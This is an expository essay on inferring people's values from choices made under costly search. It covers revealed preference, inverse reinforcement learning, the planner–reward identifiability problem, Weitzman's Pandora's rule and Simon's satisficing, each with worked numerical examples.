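# Inferring Values from Boundedly Rational Agents with Costly Search Models

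## Why inferring values needs a model of the chooser's limits

Economists who study consumer demand and computer scientists who build software to act on people's behalf often try to infer what people value from their choices. This would be easy if people knew all their options and always took the best one. In practice, people look at a few options, stop when looking further seems too much trouble, and pick from what they have seen.

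Maria is looking for work, and three jobs in her town are open to her. By her own standard, job A is worth 10, job B is worth 8 and job C is worth 5. The adverts for B and C are on the first page of a jobs site, and the advert for A is on the fifth. Maria reads only the first page, applies for B and takes it. Her choice is reasonable, since reading five pages of adverts would take an evening. But an observer who knows that all three jobs were open to her, and sees only that she took B, may wrongly conclude that she prefers B to A.

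Maria's *choice set* contains all the options open to her (A, B and C), whether or not she thinks of them. Her *consideration set*, a term from marketing research, contains the options she examines before choosing (B and C). The observer wants to infer *value*, which is how good each option is by Maria's own standard.

### Revealed preference and its hidden premise

The standard way to infer values from choices in economics is *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. If someone chooses x when y is available, we infer that she prefers x to y. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) points out that this inference works only if she considered y. In the paper's example, a person looks at the first page of search results and takes the best item there, but the item she would have liked most is on a later page.

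If we don't assume that a person considered every option, and assume nothing else about her attention, her choices are not evidence of her preferences. An observer can always claim that she picked x because she ignored everything else. Masatlioglu and colleagues recover some of the evidence by restricting how a person's attention can change when an option disappears, which is already a small model of the chooser's limits.

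Even consistent choices may not reveal what a person values. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish behavioural preferences, the ranking that would reproduce a person's choices, from mental preferences, which are what she actually likes. They imagine someone who knows his own utility but, because of a fault in his "operating system", always minimises it. His choices are consistent, but an economist would infer the reverse of his mental preferences from them. In a more ordinary example, a manager receives two candidates' files in a pile and picks the top one without reading either. An observer would conclude that the manager prefers that candidate, though the manager picked the file only because it was on top.

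### What it would take to recover values

An observer's model of an agent maps the agent's values, along with costs, beliefs and other relevant factors, to behaviour. The values are *identified* if, under the model, unlimited data would be compatible with only one set of values. They are *partially identified* if the data would rule out some sets of values but leave a range.

Suppose the observer knows that Maria read only the first page, and assumes that she took the best job she had read about. The observer can then infer that B is worth more to her than C, but A could be worth anything. This is called partial identification, and it is often the best result available. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers agents who acquire costly information before acting, and derives inequalities that a utility and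 an information cost must together satisfy to fit the agents' behavior. The result is a set of candidate pairs rather than a single one.

Computer scientists call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation (or "state"), and the system learns a policy, a rule for acting in every state. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches the behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. This requires an assumption about how rewards affect the agent's actions. A common one is the logit or Boltzmann model, in which the agent considers every option and chooses better ones exponentially more often.

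Even if that assumption is exactly right, the reward doesn't come out unique. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and Q(s,a) for the worth of that action, counting everything that follows from it. With the noise scaled to one, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the first step of the inference as

log [π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

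So the observed frequencies fix differences between actions within a state, and never the overall level. Now take any bounded function Φ that attaches a number to each state, let β be the agent's discount factor, and replace the reward r(s,a) with

r(s,a) + β·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Along any path the added terms cancel, except for the one at the starting state, which the agent can't change. Behaviour therefore stays the same. From behaviour in one environment, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) puts it, the reward is identifiable "only up to a state-dependent potential".

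This ambiguity is fairly benign. An observer who can watch the same optimal agent in enough different environments can remove most of it. The observer still can't tell whether a constant has been added to the rewards or whether they have been multiplied by a positive number, but neither changes which options the agent prefers. The ambiguity is much worse when the observer doesn't know how the agent turns its values into actions.

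### Why unlimited data does not suffice

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the point with a thought experiment in his post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. An observer has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, so nothing about the person's behaviour is left to learn. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

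Predictive accuracy, the usual standard for a good model, is no longer useful here. A perfectly accurate model of Maria predicts that she will mistakenly take job B, and software that acts on that model will make the same mistake for her. To do better than Maria, the software has to separate the parts of her behaviour that express what she wants from the parts that come from not having looked, and a model of her errors provides that distinction. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

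The lookup table alone doesn't show what Maria values. It shows that she takes A whenever A's advert is on the first page, and the natural reading is that she likes A best and doesn't scroll. But the table also fits a woman who looks at every advert and prefers jobs that employers advertise on first pages. Most people would find the second explanation absurd, but their reason comes from what they already believe about people rather than from the table.

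Christiano allows that the inference can work in narrow domains where people behave nearly rationally and a simple error model is about right, such as driving from one point to another. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company. Most error models in use when he wrote treated mistakes as random noise around good choices, whereas he sees human decisions as the product of "a complicated mess" of interacting processes. He thinks specifying how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than specifying a complete model of human behaviour.

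### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a formal version of this worry. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and laziness. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for a pair (p, R) compatible with it, meaning that p(R) = π.

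Their first result is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses the planner that outputs π regardless of the reward.

The second step is to flip signs. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If the pair (p, R) fits the behaviour π, then so does (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, a fully rational person who pursues some goal acts identically in every situation to a fully anti-rational person who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for it.

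Applied to Maria, the construction gives at least these readings:

| Planner | Reward | What Maria wants, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reads page one, takes the best job on it | A = 10, B = 8, C = 5 | A above all, but she missed it |
| Reads page one, takes the worst job on it | A = −10, B = −8, C = −5 | C, and she is lucky to have missed A |
| Takes the most rewarding action at each step | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she got |
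| Takes the least rewarding action at each step | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Anything but what she got |
| Acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |

An assistant trying to help her would send her the advert for A if it accepted the first row, steer her to C if it accepted the second, and leave her alone if it accepted the third, which is Christiano's mimicry again. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to bound the damage in terms of regret, the value lost compared with the best available policy. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that the observations can't exclude.

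The paper's main new result is that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy for "no free lunch" results like this one, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Any compatible pair produces the policy with one short extra instruction (apply the planner to the reward), so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But short programs also turn the policy into each of the last three rows of the table, so those three pairs are within a small constant of the simplest possible pair. Flipping both signs also changes the complexity by only a small constant, so simplicity can't separate the first row from the second. The argument needs a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest string. Counting running time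 as well as program length doesn't solve the problem.

Given the assumption about the language, it is proved that silly pairs lie near the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the pair people would endorse lies well above it. They point out that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that a faithful planner has to include a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is weaker than the proof because human behaviour is itself hugely complicated, so a complicated pair could still be the simplest one that produces it, particularly if brains really do contain something like a ranking and a search routine. That objection doesn't apply to the sign flip. Adding a couple of minus signs makes a pair at most a few bits longer, so simplicity gives very little basis for deciding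 whether Maria wants job A or dreads it.

### Assumptions from outside the behaviour

The inference may still be possible. People routinely attribute wishes and mistakes to each other, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about planners and rewards that they did not get from observing behaviour. The theorem applies to an observer who makes none of these assumptions, and it does not show how well an observer can do with a few good ones.

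How many assumptions it takes is disputed. A commenter on Armstrong's informal version of the argument described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and suggested that this ruled out the anti-rational reading. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reading is easy to exclude, but replied that a great many others remain, and that an observer who excludes them one by one ends up specifying the right answer by hand.

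The economists Köszegi and Rabin (2008) offer a more hopeful version of the same idea in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*. They first observe that even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour never establishes what is good for her. If a woman always picks cake over a painful death, her choices cannot rule out that she would be happiest if someone imposed the death on her without asking, because offering her the choice changes the situation. Everybody rightly assumes that this is not the case. Since every theory rests on some assumption of this kind, they propose choosing assumptions that reveal mistakes and preferences together.

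In their example, a woman who has just seen a coin land heads six times in a row can bet on tails, and win a dollar with probability 0.45 if tails comes up, or bet on heads, and win a dollar with probability 0.55 if heads comes up. She bets on tails. If we assume only that her liking for money doesn't depend on how the coin lands, she must think tails is more likely. For a fair coin, that is a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. An observer who knows she makes this mistake can use it to infer her other preferences. If, after six heads, she chooses to get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, rather than the reverse, she likes blueberries better.

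Outside knowledge can also come from observing how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. She makes the same call either way, but her procedure differs, because she consults the cards in the first case and Bob's manner in the second. Interpreting a procedure also requires assumptions about what its parts represent. In Maria's case, a log of the adverts she opened would give a partial view of her procedure.

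Researchers can also learn the link between behaviour and reward from tasks in which they already know the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a system this way without specifying a model of the person. The method still depends on an assumption about the chooser, namely that people behave in the new tasks as they did in the training tasks.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) asks how accurate a model of the person has to be. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise its more discouraging finding, that where actions vary continuously, even arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) raises a more basic doubt. It criticises behavioural economists for trying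 to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on had they reasoned correctly, and such preferences may not exist.

An assumption about search is weaker than that. Maria's limit lies in how far she looked, so the observer can accept her comparison of B with C and only has to suppose that she would have judged A by the same standard had she read the advert. Martin Weitzman's model of costly search formalizes this idea, and Herbert Simon's satisficing, in which people take the first option that is good enough, is closely related. Fixing the planner in this way rules out every row of the table but the first and ranks B above C, but it doesn't yet show where A belongs. Maria may have skipped the later pages because she expected little from them, or because she was tired, and these explanations have different implications for what she values. Is the search model, in which people spend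 time, effort or money examining options and then take the best one examined, close enough to how they really choose, and does it rule out enough, for an observer to recover what they value?

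## Pandora's rule: how search costs limit which options are examined

Early economic models of search mostly assumed that all options look alike until the searcher examines them, so the searcher only had to decide when to stop. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) lets the options differ before they are examined. The searcher then also has to decide what to examine next, so the model predicts which options enter the consideration set as well as how many.

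### Weitzman's problem

Weitzman calls his searcher Pandora and gives her several closed boxes, each with a prize inside. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but she keeps only one prize. She wants to maximise the expected value of the prize she keeps minus the total cost of opening boxes. If she finds nothing she wants, she falls back on an outside option, such as her present job if she is looking for a new one.

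The model makes the following assumptions:

- Pandora knows that every box exists, and she can open them in any order.
- For each box, she knows the probability of every prize it might contain. The prizes are independent, so opening one box tells her nothing about the others.
- She knows what each box costs to open.
- Opening a box shows her exactly what its prize is worth to her.
- She can go back to any box she has opened and take its prize at no extra cost.
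- She can't take a prize from a box she hasn't opened.

Weitzman also allowed for delays and interest, which much of the later work leaves out. He described many of his assumptions as unrealistic, and others have since relaxed them. For example, *Nested Search* (Zhang, 2026) allows correlated prizes and gradual inspection.

In Maria's case, the boxes are job adverts and the search cost is the effort of finding and reading one. She has a rough idea of what a job might be worth to her before she reads the advert, and she learns its actual value by reading it.

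In principle, Pandora could plan her whole search by working backwards. Let S be the set of boxes that are still closed and y the value of the best prize she has found so far, counting the outside option. Write cᵢ for the cost of box i and vᵢ for the value of its prize. The most she can expect from this point on is

W(S, y) = max{ y, max over i in S of ( −cᵢ + E[W(S without i, max(y, vᵢ))] ) }.

The first term is what she gets if she stops. The second is what she gets if she opens the best next box and continues optimally. To use this formula directly, she would have to solve it for every set of boxes that might still be closed, and 20 boxes have more than a million such sets. Weitzman showed that she can make the same decisions using a single number for each box.

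### The reservation value

That number comes from a simpler problem. Suppose only one box is closed, opening it costs c, and Pandora already has a prize worth y. If she stops, she gets y. If she opens the box, she pays c and keeps the better of y and the box's prize v, so she expects −c + E[max(y, v)].

The better of the two prizes is worth y plus whatever the new prize adds, so max(y, v) = y + max(v − y, 0). Opening the box is therefore worthwhile exactly when

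E[max(v − y, 0)] > c.

The left side is the average improvement on what she has, and a box that would be a large improvement on a poor prize is a smaller improvement on a good one. As y rises, the average improvement falls until it equals the cost. The value of y at which this happens is the box's *reservation value* z, which satisfies

c = E[max(v − z, 0)].

Pandora would pay to open the box if the prize she already had were worth less than z, and would leave the box closed if her prize were worth more.

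Take a box that pays R with probability p and nothing otherwise. An improvement on z happens only if the box pays R, so the equation becomes c = p(R − z), and

z = R − c/p.

The term c/p is the average total cost of opening boxes of this kind until one contains the reward. The formula holds when the box is worth opening on its own, that is, when pR ≥ c. If c > pR, z is negative and even an empty box is worth more than z, so the equation gives z = pR − c instead. Pandora never opens such a box if her outside option is worth 0.

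A box's reservation value z depends on the prizes above z, so a small chance of a very good prize can make it high. Unlike the average prize, it doesn't depend on how probability is spread among the prizes below z, because those prizes would not improve on z. Weitzman shows that if two boxes have the same cost and average prize, the one with more spread-out prizes has a reservation value at least as high as the other's.

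Weitzman's example is a research department that can develop two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Alpha costs less, and its savings have a higher average, a higher minimum and a lower variance. But *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023), which leaves out the delays and interest in Weitzman's version, gives alpha a reservation value of 70 and omega one of 140. Omega's would still be 140 if its failures saved 100 instead of nothing.

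### The order rule and the stopping rule

Weitzman proved that the following policy, which he called Pandora's rule, is optimal:

- **Order:** if Pandora opens another box, it should be the closed box with the highest reservation value.
- **Stopping:** she should stop as soon as the best prize she has found is worth more than the reservation value of every closed box, and take that prize.

The research department should therefore develop omega first, even though alpha would be the better choice if it could develop only one. Without delays and interest, the expected net saving is 78 if it starts with omega and 75 if it starts with alpha. If it starts with alpha, it will want to develop omega whatever the result, so it always pays for both. If it starts with omega, it can skip alpha whenever omega succeeds, which saves 15 a fifth of the time, or 3 on average. In Weitzman's original version,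 with delays and interest, starting with omega is still better, but by less (56.3 against 55.9).

An option that might end the search is worth examining early. People sometimes do this when they apply for a job they probably won't get before applying for safer ones. But the rule assumes Pandora is free to keep searching. If she could open only a fixed number of boxes, opening those with the highest reservation values could be a mistake.

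Pandora calculates each box's reservation value as if she would stop right after opening it, ignoring all the others. Surprisingly, the resulting policy is optimal even though she may keep searching for a long time. Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, explain this by recasting the boxes as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines to play. John Gittins proved that the gambler can play optimally by giving each machine a score that depends on that machine alone and always playing the one with the highest score.

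### An example with three boxes

In a new example, Pandora has an outside option worth 0 and three boxes. Each box contains either the prize shown or nothing.

| Box | Prize | Probability of prize | Cost | Average prize minus cost | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 10 − 1/0.5 = 8 |
| B | 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 7 − 0.8/0.8 = 6 |
| C | 20 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 20 − 1.5/0.1 = 5 |

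Pandora opens box A first. Half the time she finds 10, which is more than the reservation values of B and C, so she stops. Otherwise A is empty and she opens B. With probability 0.8, B contains 7, which is more than C's reservation value of 5, so she stops. She opens C only if both A and B are empty, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

So she opens A with probability 1, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.1. She takes the prize from A with probability 0.5, from B with probability 0.4 and from C with probability 0.01. With probability 0.09, all three boxes are empty.

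Her expected prize is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.01 × 20 = 8. Her expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.55, so her expected net payoff is 6.45.

Box B would be the best choice if she could open only one, but opening it first would lower her payoff to 6.05. Even if B contained 7, she would still open A, because A's reservation value is 8. She would therefore pay for B every time instead of half the time, which would cost her an extra 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on average.

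If Pandora could see inside all the boxes for free, she would take the prize from C the 10% of the time it was there. Because she has to search, she takes it only 1% of the time. The other 9% of the time, she settles for 10 or 7 and leaves a prize worth 20 in a closed box, much as Maria took job B without seeing the advert for A. She hasn't made a mistake, since no other policy would do better on average.

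### Why no other policy does better

Weitzman proved his result by induction on the number of boxes and called the proof "quite technical". Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl found a shorter argument in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (2016) while studying auctions in which bidders must pay to learn what an item is worth to them.

Imagine that an investor offers to pay the cost of opening a box. In return, if the prize is worth more than z, Pandora must take it and hand over the excess. The investor's average income from this deal is E[max(v − z, 0)], which by the definition of z is exactly c, so the investor breaks even. Pandora can now open the box for free, but the prize is never worth more than z to her. It is worth

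w = min(v, z).

This is the box's *effective value*. Kleinberg and colleagues call it the "covered call value", after a similar arrangement in options trading.

If Pandora made this deal for every box, she could open them all for free and take the one with the highest effective value. Her expected payoff would be E[max w], where the maximum includes the outside option. The proof shows that no search policy can give her a higher expected payoff when she pays the costs herself, and that Pandora's rule gives her exactly E[max w].

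For any policy, let Iᵢ be 1 if Pandora opens box i and 0 if she doesn't, and let Aᵢ be 1 if she takes its prize and 0 if she doesn't. With an outside option worth 0, her expected net payoff is E[Σ(Aᵢvᵢ − Iᵢcᵢ)]. When she decides whether to open a box, she doesn't know what is in it, so Iᵢ is independent of vᵢ. This means that we can replace cᵢ with max(vᵢ − zᵢ, 0), which has the same average:

E[Σ(Aᵢvᵢ − Iᵢcᵢ)] = E[Σ(Aᵢvᵢ − Iᵢ max(vᵢ − zᵢ, 0))].

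She can only take a prize from a box she has opened, so Aᵢ is never greater than Iᵢ. Replacing Iᵢ with Aᵢ therefore subtracts the same amount or less, and

E[Σ(Aᵢvᵢ − Iᵢ max(vᵢ − zᵢ, 0))] ≤ E[Σ Aᵢ min(vᵢ, zᵢ)] ≤ E[max w].

The last step holds because she takes at most one prize, and its effective value can't be higher than the highest one.

A policy reaches this upper limit if Pandora always takes any prize she finds that is worth more than its box's reservation value, and always ends up with the option that has the highest effective value.

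Pandora's rule meets the first condition because she opens the boxes in descending order of reservation value. If she opens a box and finds a prize worth more than z, it is also worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed, so she stops. The prize is also better than anything she found earlier, since she would not have opened this box if she already had a prize worth more than z.

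The second condition is a result in its own right, because it tells an observer which option Pandora will choose.

### Pandora ends up with the highest effective value

Mark Armstrong's *Ordered Consumer Search* (2016) gives a short proof. This Armstrong is an economist, not the Armstrong of the planner theorem. Suppose box j has a lower effective value than box i. Ignoring ties, there are two cases to check.

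If i has the higher reservation value, Pandora opens it before j. She then takes j's prize only if i's prize is worth less than both j's reservation value (otherwise she would have stopped) and j's prize. Then i's prize is worth less than j's effective value, so i's effective value is lower than j's, which contradicts the assumption.

If j has the higher reservation value, she opens j first. The effective value of j is below i's, and therefore below both reservation values, so it must equal j's prize. That prize is worth less than i's reservation value, so she won't settle for it without opening i, which contains a better prize.

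In both cases she doesn't take j. Since this is true of every box with less than the highest effective value, she must end up with the option that has the highest. Armstrong illustrates the result with three boxes:

| Box | Reservation value | Prize | Effective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Pandora opens box 2 and finds a prize worth 4. Box 1 has a reservation value of 5, so she opens it too, finds a prize worth only 2, and takes the prize in box 2. She never opens box 3, which contains the best prize. We can predict her choice from the effective values without tracing these steps.

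Choi, Dai and Kim (2016), in *Shopping and Pricing on Online Marketplaces*, show that a single comparison of effective values covers every path by which a shopper could come to buy from a given seller. With two sellers, A and B, she can come to buy from A in three ways: she visits A first and buys immediately, she visits B first and then buys from A, or she visits A, looks at B and returns to A. The number of such paths grows exponentially with the number of sellers. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, both Armstrong and Choi and colleagues discovered this simplification independently of Kleinberg and colleagues.

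The same method gives Pandora's expected payoff in the example with boxes A, B and C. Their effective values are 8, 6 and 5 when they contain a prize, and 0 when they don't. The highest of the three is 8 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.01. Its average is 4 + 2.4 + 0.05 = 6.45, the same as before. This calculation doesn't subtract search costs separately because the reservation values already include them.

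A person who follows Pandora's rule makes the same final choices as someone who knows everything about every option and values each at min(v, z), its effective value, instead of v. An observer who ignores search will therefore mistake effective values for actual values. The two can differ a lot, because effective values also depend on search costs and on what the person expected to find.

Choi and colleagues make the difference concrete by splitting the value of a product into two parts. The shopper can see one part, x, in the list of search results, and has to click on the product to learn the other part, y. In their model, every click costs the same amount s, and the hidden part has the same probability distribution for every product. If we count the price as part of x, the reservation value is x + y\*, where y\* satisfies s = E[max(y − y\*, 0)], and the effective value is

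x + min(y, y\*).

The visible part, x, counts in full, while the hidden part counts only up to y\*. When clicking takes almost no effort, y\* is very high and both parts affect the choice equally. When clicking takes so much effort that the shopper looks at one product at most, only x affects which one she buys. Suppose Maria's search results show each job's title and employer, but its hours are in the full advert. If reading adverts is a lot of effort for her, her choices will mostly reflect her views about titles and employers, even if she cares just as much about hours.

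Because of the cap, Pandora's choice also doesn't reveal how much she likes the option she takes. Once she finds a prize worth more than its box's reservation value, she takes it, however large the difference.

Armstrong's proof assumes only that Pandora follows the rule, using whatever reservation values her beliefs about the boxes imply. Those beliefs must be correct for the rule to maximise her expected payoff, but the proof holds even if they are wrong. If she is too pessimistic about a box, its reservation value will be too low and she may never open it, but she will still choose the option with the highest min(v, z).

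### How effort changes what Pandora examines

So far the costs have been fixed, but the effort of examining an option depends on the person and the occasion. Maria will find it harder to read adverts after a day's work than on a free morning. Suppose the costs of boxes A, B and C all double, or all halve, while the prizes and their probabilities stay the same.

| | Costs doubled | Original costs | Costs halved |
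|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation values of A, B, C | 6, 5, −1 | 8, 6, 5 | 9, 6.5, 12.5 |
| Order | A, B | A, B, C | C, A, B |
| Probability of opening A, B, C | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.45, 1 |
| Probability of choosing A, B, C | 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.01 | 0.45, 0.36, 0.1 |
| Probability of ending with nothing | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average number of boxes opened | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.35 |
| Expected net payoff | 5 | 6.45 | 7.64 |

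When the costs double, opening C costs 3, more than its average prize of 2. Its reservation value falls to −1, below the outside option, so Pandora never opens it, even when A and B are empty. When the costs halve, C's reservation value rises to 12.5 and she opens it first.

C moves so much because its prize is unlikely. The formula z = R − c/p divides the cost by the probability of success, so a given increase in cost lowers z most when that probability is small. At the original costs, c/p is 2 for A, 1 for B and 15 for C. If all the costs fall by about 7%, C overtakes B, and if they fall by about 23%, it also overtakes A. If they rise by more than a third, C drops out of the search.

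With the costs halved, Pandora always gets the best prize available, even though she often leaves some boxes closed. She opens C first, and if it contains 20, she stops. If it is empty, she opens A, and 10 is the best prize she could find. She makes the same choices she would make if she could see inside every box for free, so an observer who assumed she had full information would predict them correctly.

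Lower search costs can make Pandora less likely to examine some options. When the costs halve, her probability of opening A falls from 1 to 0.9 and her probability of opening B falls from 0.5 to 0.45, because she now opens C before either of them and sometimes stops there. An observer who saw her open A less often might wrongly conclude that A had become harder to examine or that she had come to expect less of it.

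Halving only C's cost changes behaviour in the same way. C's reservation value is again 12.5, while those of A and B stay at 8 and 6, so Pandora opens the boxes in the order C, A, B. She also opens and chooses each box exactly as often as when all the costs halve. A website could cause this change by moving one advert to a more convenient place, even if its users' tiredness and preferences stayed the same.

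## Satisficing: stopping at the first option that is good enough

To calculate a box's reservation value, Pandora has to know what the box costs to open and how likely each prize is. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon doubted that people make calculations of this kind. Writing more than twenty years before Weitzman, he was criticizing the "economic man" of textbooks, who knows his options, ranks all the outcomes and computes which action is best. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complicated, so he proposed a less demanding procedure.

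### Simon's procedure

In the simplest version, a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of ranking them all. She examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. The boundary between the two groups is her *aspiration level*, a term Simon took from psychology. This procedure is called *satisficing*, to distinguish it from maximising.

One of Simon's examples is a man selling his house who regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. This puts $16,000 and $25,000 in the same group, although he would rather have $25,000. Simon notes that the offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he never compares the two. Sorting prices into two groups may also be a reasonable approximation if extra money matters less to him the more he gets.

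*Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) formalizes satisficing using the value v of each option, an aspiration level t, and a search order. The agent examines options x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in that order and takes the first one for which v(xᵢ) ≥ t. If no option reaches t, she goes back and takes the best. In Simon's account, a person who finds nothing satisfactory instead either lowers her aspiration level or looks for options she hadn't considered, and more persistent people search more for new options.

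Suppose Maria reads the advert for job C (worth 5), then the one for B (worth 8), then the one for A (worth 10). What she takes depends on her aspiration level:

| Aspiration level | Adverts she reads | Job she takes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | C | C |
| 7 | C, B | B |
| 9 | C, B, A | A |
| 12 | C, B, A | A, as the best of a disappointing lot |

Her values are the same in every row, but she ends up in three different jobs. She acts the same way with a level of 9 as with a level of 12, so an observer can't tell whether A met her standard or she settled for it.

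### When satisficing is optimal

Satisficing, which Simon offered as an alternative to optimising, is the optimal policy in some circumstances. Suppose each of Pandora's boxes costs c to open, and the prizes are independent draws from one distribution, which she knows. All the boxes then have the same reservation value z, so it doesn't matter which she opens first. Under Pandora's rule, she keeps opening boxes until she finds a prize worth more than z, and takes the best prize if she runs out of boxes. This is satisficing with an aspiration level of z, where z solves the same equation as before: c = E[max(v − z, 0)].

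The level stays the same throughout the search because z depends only on the cost of opening a box and the distribution of prizes. Dean (2017) notes in the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* that the level doesn't change with the number of boxes either.

For a worked example, let the values be spread evenly between 0 and 100. A new option beats z with probability (100 − z)/100, and when it does, it beats z by (100 − z)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected improvement, so the optimal level satisfies

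(100 − z)² / 200 = c.

With an unlimited supply of options, this gives:

| Cost per option | Aspiration level | Chance that an option reaches it | Options examined on average | Average value of the option taken | Average value minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10% | 10 | 95 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 20% | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 8 | 60 | 40% | 2.5 | 80 | 60 |

Each time the cost quadruples, the gap between the aspiration level and 100 doubles and the number of options examined halves. The last column equals the aspiration level because an agent with an option exactly at that level is indifferent between stopping and continuing to search, and with an unlimited supply of options, continuing is the same as starting over.

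With only ten options, the level for a cost of 2 is still 80. The agent examines about 4.5 of them on average, and about 11% of the time none reaches 80 and she takes the best of the ten. The level does depend on the values she expects to find. If all the values rise by 10, the level rises by 10. If they run from 25 to 75 instead of from 0 to 100, the level drops from 80 to about 61, even though the average value is unchanged.

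A constant level is optimal only under these assumptions. Someone who doesn't know the distribution should learn from what she sees, and a run of poor options should lower her expectations of the rest. Deadlines also matter if she can't return to options she has refused. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best policy for the house seller, who loses each offer he turns down. On any day, the seller's lowest acceptable price should equal what he can expect to get later if he refuses today. Suppose he receives one offer a day, with every price between 0 and 100 equally likely, and has to sell by a certain date. On the last day he should accept anything. The day before, he should accept offers above 50, because he would get 50 on average by waiting. His lowest acceptable price is 62.5 one day earlier and about 69.5 the day before that. A standard that falls over time may therefore result from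 careful calculation.

### A calculated level or a rule of thumb

Simon derived the optimal price but argued that real sellers don't compute it, because they would need almost complete information about the offers still to come. He expected a seller with "a more bumbling kind of rationality" to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price until he accepts one. More generally, he suggested that people's aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. He thought people usually don't know what it costs to discover another option, so they can't weigh that cost against the benefit.

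The optimal policy and the rule of thumb can look alike, since both accept the first option above some level, and that level tends to be lower when search is hard. But an observer can learn much more from an optimal level. Suppose the observer knows that values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that the agent knows it too. If the agent accepts options above 60 and refuses the rest, examining an option must cost her 8. If examining an option costs her 2, anything she accepts before running out of options must be worth at least 80.

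Changes in cost would be even more useful. Suppose people accept a certain job when reading an advert costs them 8, but reject it when reading costs 2. If their acceptance levels are optimal, the job is worth between 60 and 80 to them, and less than the jobs they still accept. By varying the cost in small steps, the observer could place every job on a scale. This only works if people don't remember the adverts from earlier rounds, since they wouldn't need to read those again. In practice the observer would have to combine data from many people and assume that they have the same values.

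None of this works if the level is a habit. Maria may have formed hers in a year when jobs were scarce and kept it. The observer could then infer little from it about how much effort it takes her to read an advert now or what she expects the next one to offer. If the level did not change when adverts became easier to read, she would keep accepting the same jobs, and the observer would learn nothing new about how she ranks them.

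Laboratory evidence in *Search and Satisficing*, by Caplin, Dean and Martin, suggests that people only partly follow the optimal policy. Subjects set a lower level for what counted as good enough when options were harder to evaluate, as the policy requires, but a higher one when there were more options, which the policy doesn't require. Caplin, Dean and Martin suggest that their subjects may have brought a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking at more options also teaches people what is available.

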